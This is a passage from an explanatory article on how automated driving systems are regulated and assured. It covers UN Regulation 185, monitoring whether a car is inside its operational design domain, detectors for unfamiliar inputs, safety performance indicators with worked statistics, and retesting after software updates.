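GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the forum's working papers, describes proposed guidance under which assessors may run their own tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. A test just outside would show whether the car detects that it has left the ODD. Another proposal lists four ways to describe coverage (operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules) and states that none is enough by itself. A third calls for manufacturers to test with a realistic range of users, not only engineers. If a car crashes during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the automated system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

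### Why the regulations set few pass marks

Most of the driving requirements have no numbers. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

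There are good reasons not to set a fixed list of tests or a numerical limit on deaths. No single list would be useful for both a shuttle that drives slowly around a car park and a lorry on a motorway, and a developer who knows the list can tune the vehicle to pass it. A fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it meets a limit on deaths. The European Union had already concluded, in rules published on EUR-Lex, that the complexity of these systems requires manufacturers to supply documentation as well as pass tests. Leaving out fixed numbers also lets countries with different legal systems use the same text.

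The main objection is that the company making the safety claim also chooses how to test it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, warned that safety cases "should not rely solely on manufacturer assertions" and called for independent checks or a regulator-led evaluation, according to Collision Repair Mag. The UN rules let a regulator ask for more evidence, but the regulator needs staff who can find the weak point in several thousand pages written by the people who know the system best.

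Without numerical criteria, two regulators can also reach opposite verdicts on the same car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) says the rules require the car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard, and would allow several approaches. Suppose one company assumes that such a driver reacts in one second, and another assumes one and a half. At 50 km/h, the second driver travels seven metres farther before braking, so a collision that the first company would have to prevent could count as unavoidable for the second.

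Sidley notes that US federal vehicle standards, by contrast, must be specific and objective, and thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations. China's representative said the country's national rule would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Some of the difficulty comes from how Regulation 185 is drafted. In October 2026 Britain listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them, and called its definition of "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent. The European Commission has proposed measurable criteria for the events that companies must report, and a formal process for reviewing an approval in response to those reports (GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises both papers). A working group has until January 2029 to submit amendments.

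A compromise would be to let each manufacturer choose its own numbers but make it state them before release and report against them afterwards. A company could still choose lenient limits, but a regulator could compare them with other companies' limits. The company would also have to make its assumptions measurable.

### Checking that the car is inside its ODD

A car can directly check some conditions of its operational design domain (ODD), such as its speed, its position on the map and the time of sunset. It has to infer others. It can estimate visibility from how far its laser scanner detects objects, but it may detect ice on the road only when a wheel slips.

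The check also takes time. Suppose the ODD requires 100 metres of visibility, and the software averages its estimate over five seconds so that a puff of exhaust isn't mistaken for fog. At 100 km/h the car travels 139 metres in those five seconds, so a car that drives into a fog bank is well outside its ODD before it begins to respond. The designers could make it respond at 150 metres of visibility instead of 100, which helps if the fog thickens gradually but not if the bank has a sharp edge.

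The car then needs to stop somewhere safe. The UN rules call this a mitigated risk condition, and a Canadian proposal gives stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space as examples. Stopping in the lane is a poor choice in fog. If the fog covers a whole city, hundreds of cars may stop at the same time, much as Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut. The European Commission's proposals include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

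The cars' count of ODD exits leaves out any exits that the monitor missed, so the developers need a separate source of information to find out how well the monitor works. They could compare the cars' logs with readings from roadside weather stations and calculate how long the cars drove in fog that the monitor did not detect.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ODD monitor checks conditions that somebody has listed. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs that the list doesn't cover. It compares each camera image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Bensalem and colleagues proposed one such detector, which draws boxes around groups of past inputs.

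Such a detector can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm about a familiar one. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and developers can choose between two alarm settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar scenes that raise an alarm | 95% | 60% |
| Share of familiar scenes that raise an alarm | 1% | 0.01% |
| Correct alarms per million scenes | 95 | 60 |
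| False alarms per million scenes | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 37.5% |

With the sensitive setting, more than 99% of alarms are false. If the car braked hard at each one, the detector would probably cause more crashes than it prevented. A false alarm does much less harm if the car only slows slightly or saves the scene for an engineer to review later, so a developer could use the sensitive setting for those responses and the cautious one for stopping.

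The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure on ordinary driving. The 95% detection rate is much more doubtful, because developers have to measure it on unfamiliar scenes they chose themselves. A detector that catches snow and kangaroos may still miss something they didn't think to test, such as a dog on an invisible leash.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. The network may handle a purple bus correctly, yet overlook a pedestrian in an ordinary coat on an ordinary street. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag the missed pedestrian, because nothing in the scene is unfamiliar.

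Runtime monitors can check the machine's actions as well as its inputs. A workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describes a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 written requirements covering, for example, where and how hard to grip. Monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately inserted, and trials on a physical arm exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Because the engineers had already thought of the inserted faults, detecting them is better evidence that the monitors work than that the list of requirements is complete.

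### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, connects measurements like these to the safety case. It calls for developers to define safety performance indicators, each of which sets a threshold for a measured quantity and is linked to a particular claim or assumption. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have reason to think that the claim or assumption is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

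This differs from an ordinary performance figure. The average number of hard brakings per 1,000 km may be interesting, but it is a safety performance indicator only if some claim depends on it. For closed lanes, the developers might use these:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unmapped closures are rare | Closures found per 10,000 km | A count that would occur less than 0.5% of the time if the assumed rate were true |
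| The car recognises a closure early enough to leave the lane | Share of closures recognised less than 100 metres ahead | 1% |
| Remote staff answer before the car has to stop | Share of requests that take longer than 20 seconds | 2% |
| The car stays out of closed lanes | Entries into closed lanes | One, which triggers an investigation |

The first three are leading indicators, because they can change before anything dangerous happens. Entries into closed lanes are a lagging indicator. At the claimed rate, one would occur every 10 million km, so vehicles would have been driving with the fault for a while before there were enough entries to count.

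A leading indicator needs evidence linking it to harm. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two simple indicators on records of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This is a good result for such crude measures, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would still be false. The test also covered only human drivers, so it doesn't show how well these measures would predict crashes caused by software errors, such as mistaking a closed lane for free space.

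In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described Europe's safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

### Seven closures in 20,000 km

Suppose the developers release the car and it finds seven unmapped closures in its first 20,000 km. They had assumed one per 10,000 km, so they expected two. If closures occur independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* closures is

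*P*(*k*) = e^(−2) · 2^*k* / *k*!

The probabilities of zero to six closures add up to 0.9955, so the probability of seven or more is about 0.0045, or one in 220. Either something unusual has happened or the assumption is wrong, and the developers should re-examine it.

Their best estimate is now 3.5 closures per 10,000 km, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.2. If the car still fails at one closure in 1,000, it will enter a closed lane 3.5 times in 10 million km instead of once. The safety case no longer supports its claim, even though the car hasn't changed. The developers could add closures to the map sooner, keep the cars off the affected roads, or improve the software until it fails at no more than one closure in 3,500.

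Before doing any of this, the developers should check whether the seven closures were separate. If the car passed one set of roadworks six times and another once, it found only two sets, and the chance of finding two or more is 59%. That result would give no reason to doubt the assumption about how often roadworks appear. But the car still faced a closed lane seven times, so the developers may also need an assumption about how often it returns to the same place.

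The count can be too low as well, because a car that fails to recognise a closure won't report it. Suppose the cars record 40 closures in a month, the road authority lists 50 on the same roads, and 30 appear on both lists. The cars found 30 of the authority's 50, or 60%. If they found the same share of all closures, the true number is about 40/0.6, or 67. This estimate requires the two lists to be independent, and it will be too low if both tend to miss short night-time closures.

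The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. If the developers tested 100 assumptions this way every day, they would get a false alarm about every two days. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes, and this one already misses many. If closures had become twice as common as assumed, the chance of finding seven or more in 20,000 km would be only 11%. Over 200,000 km, a threshold of 33 closures has about the same false-alarm rate and would detect the doubling 88% of the time. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers that distance in about ten hours, so a large operator has little reason to use the shorter distance.

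### Retesting after an update or a move

An update or a move to a new city can invalidate earlier safety evidence without anyone noticing, as the change to Waymo's predictions did before the school-bus recall. Repeating every test after every update would be safest but is rarely practical, so developers have to decide which results still apply.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still apply |
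|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Detector scores, track comparisons, tests of the whole car | Frequency of closures, braking trials |
| New planner | Simulated closures, tests of the whole car | Detector scores, frequency of closures |
| New camera | Detector scores, the simulator's camera model, track comparisons, tests of the whole car | Frequency of closures, braking trials |
| New city | Frequency of closures, detector scores on local cones and signs, map checks | Braking trials, simulated closures that resemble the local ones |

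The entries in the right-hand column are also assumptions. Results from braking trials in a dry city may not apply in a snowy one, and a retrained detector may send slightly different positions to an unchanged planner.

If a new city has the same kinds of scenario in different proportions, the developers can reweight the old failure probabilities, as with the foggy autumn. They need to run new tests if the scenarios themselves differ, for example because road workers there use different barriers.

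Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, automated part of this decision for the self-parking car from the FOCETA project. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety case as logical rules. The top claim holds if the requirements are valid, each component is safe, and the whole system is safe.
2. Each rule lists the inputs of the claim, such as the detector, its training data or the ODD.
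3. A program runs the testing and verification tools and stores their results as evidence. If a step fails, it reports which one.
4. When an input changes, the program finds the claims that depend on it, directly or through other claims, and renews only those.

Under the published rules, retraining the detector affects the claims about the detector and the whole system, but not those about the planner and the steering. This saves work, but it is safe only to the extent that the rules are complete. For example, the claim about the planner depends on the planner and the formal requirements but not on the ODD. If the operator moved the car to a car park with steep ramps without changing the requirements, the program would keep the old evidence for the planner. A person still has to read the results, because the program in the example code records the claim about scenario testing once the testing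 tool has run, even though the tool's output is a list of critical scenarios in which the car may have failed.

A safety case that developers keep updating in this way is often called dynamic. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to regulatory approval. The regulator would approve particular uses in particular places and revise the list as evidence comes in, rather than approve a machine once. They compare this with drug regulation, where regulators may first approve a medicine for a few patients under close supervision.

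One example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone will land this way more often in a city than in a suburb. Approval for the suburb therefore shouldn't carry over to the city. But the designers could ask for approval of a different use in the city, with the drone coming down only on marked rooftops.

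Testing would have three stages. The first takes place in the laboratory and on models, where changes are easy to make. In the second, testers put the machine into difficult situations under close control to find out where it fails. In the third, the machine works under supervision within its approved uses, and the supervision relaxes as evidence builds up. A machine can also go back a stage, as happened when Waymo withdrew from freeways in 2026, though in California a state regulator had to force the withdrawal.

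The arrangement limits how many people a mistaken assumption can harm at first. But it works only if the regulator is willing to withdraw permission from a service that people have come to depend on, and if there is enough evidence before each extension. If a company adds a new city every month, there won't be enough time to measure the slower indicators in one city before the next is added.

Some regulators would prefer to check a company's procedures rather than each update. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering data, development, testing and changes, instead of seeking a new approval for every updated model (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Approving each update separately would be slow and could delay urgent corrections, but an audit of procedures might well have missed the school-bus fault.

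### The uncertainty that remains

Burton and colleagues argue that no amount of evidence can remove all uncertainty about whether a safety argument is sound. The environment is too complex to describe completely, it keeps changing, and nobody can fully explain how a large network will respond to it. An earlier paper by Burton and Benjamin Herd, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, traces this uncertainty to three things an argument has to assert: its context, its evidence and its inferences.

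The closed-lane argument has all three. The frequency of closures is asserted context, and seven closures in 20,000 km can overturn it. The simulated failure rate is asserted evidence, which depends on the simulator. The inference is the multiplication of the two rates, and it is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose the car drives equally in two cities. One has 0.2 closures per 10,000 km, and the car fails at one in 10,000 of them. The other has 1.8 closures per 10,000 km, and the car fails at 19 in 10,000. The averages are one closure per 10,000 km and one failure per 1,000 closures, as the developers assumed. But the car fails most often where closures are most common, so it enters a closed lane 1.7 times in 10 million km instead of once.

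Burton and Herd ask developers to examine each kind of assertion for weaknesses, to combine measurements with reasoned argument about the causes of failure, and to keep revising the argument after release as new uncertainties appear. For the two cities, that means recording closures and failures separately for each city. A fleet-wide average would hide the problem until cars had entered enough closed lanes for someone to notice that most of them were in the same city.
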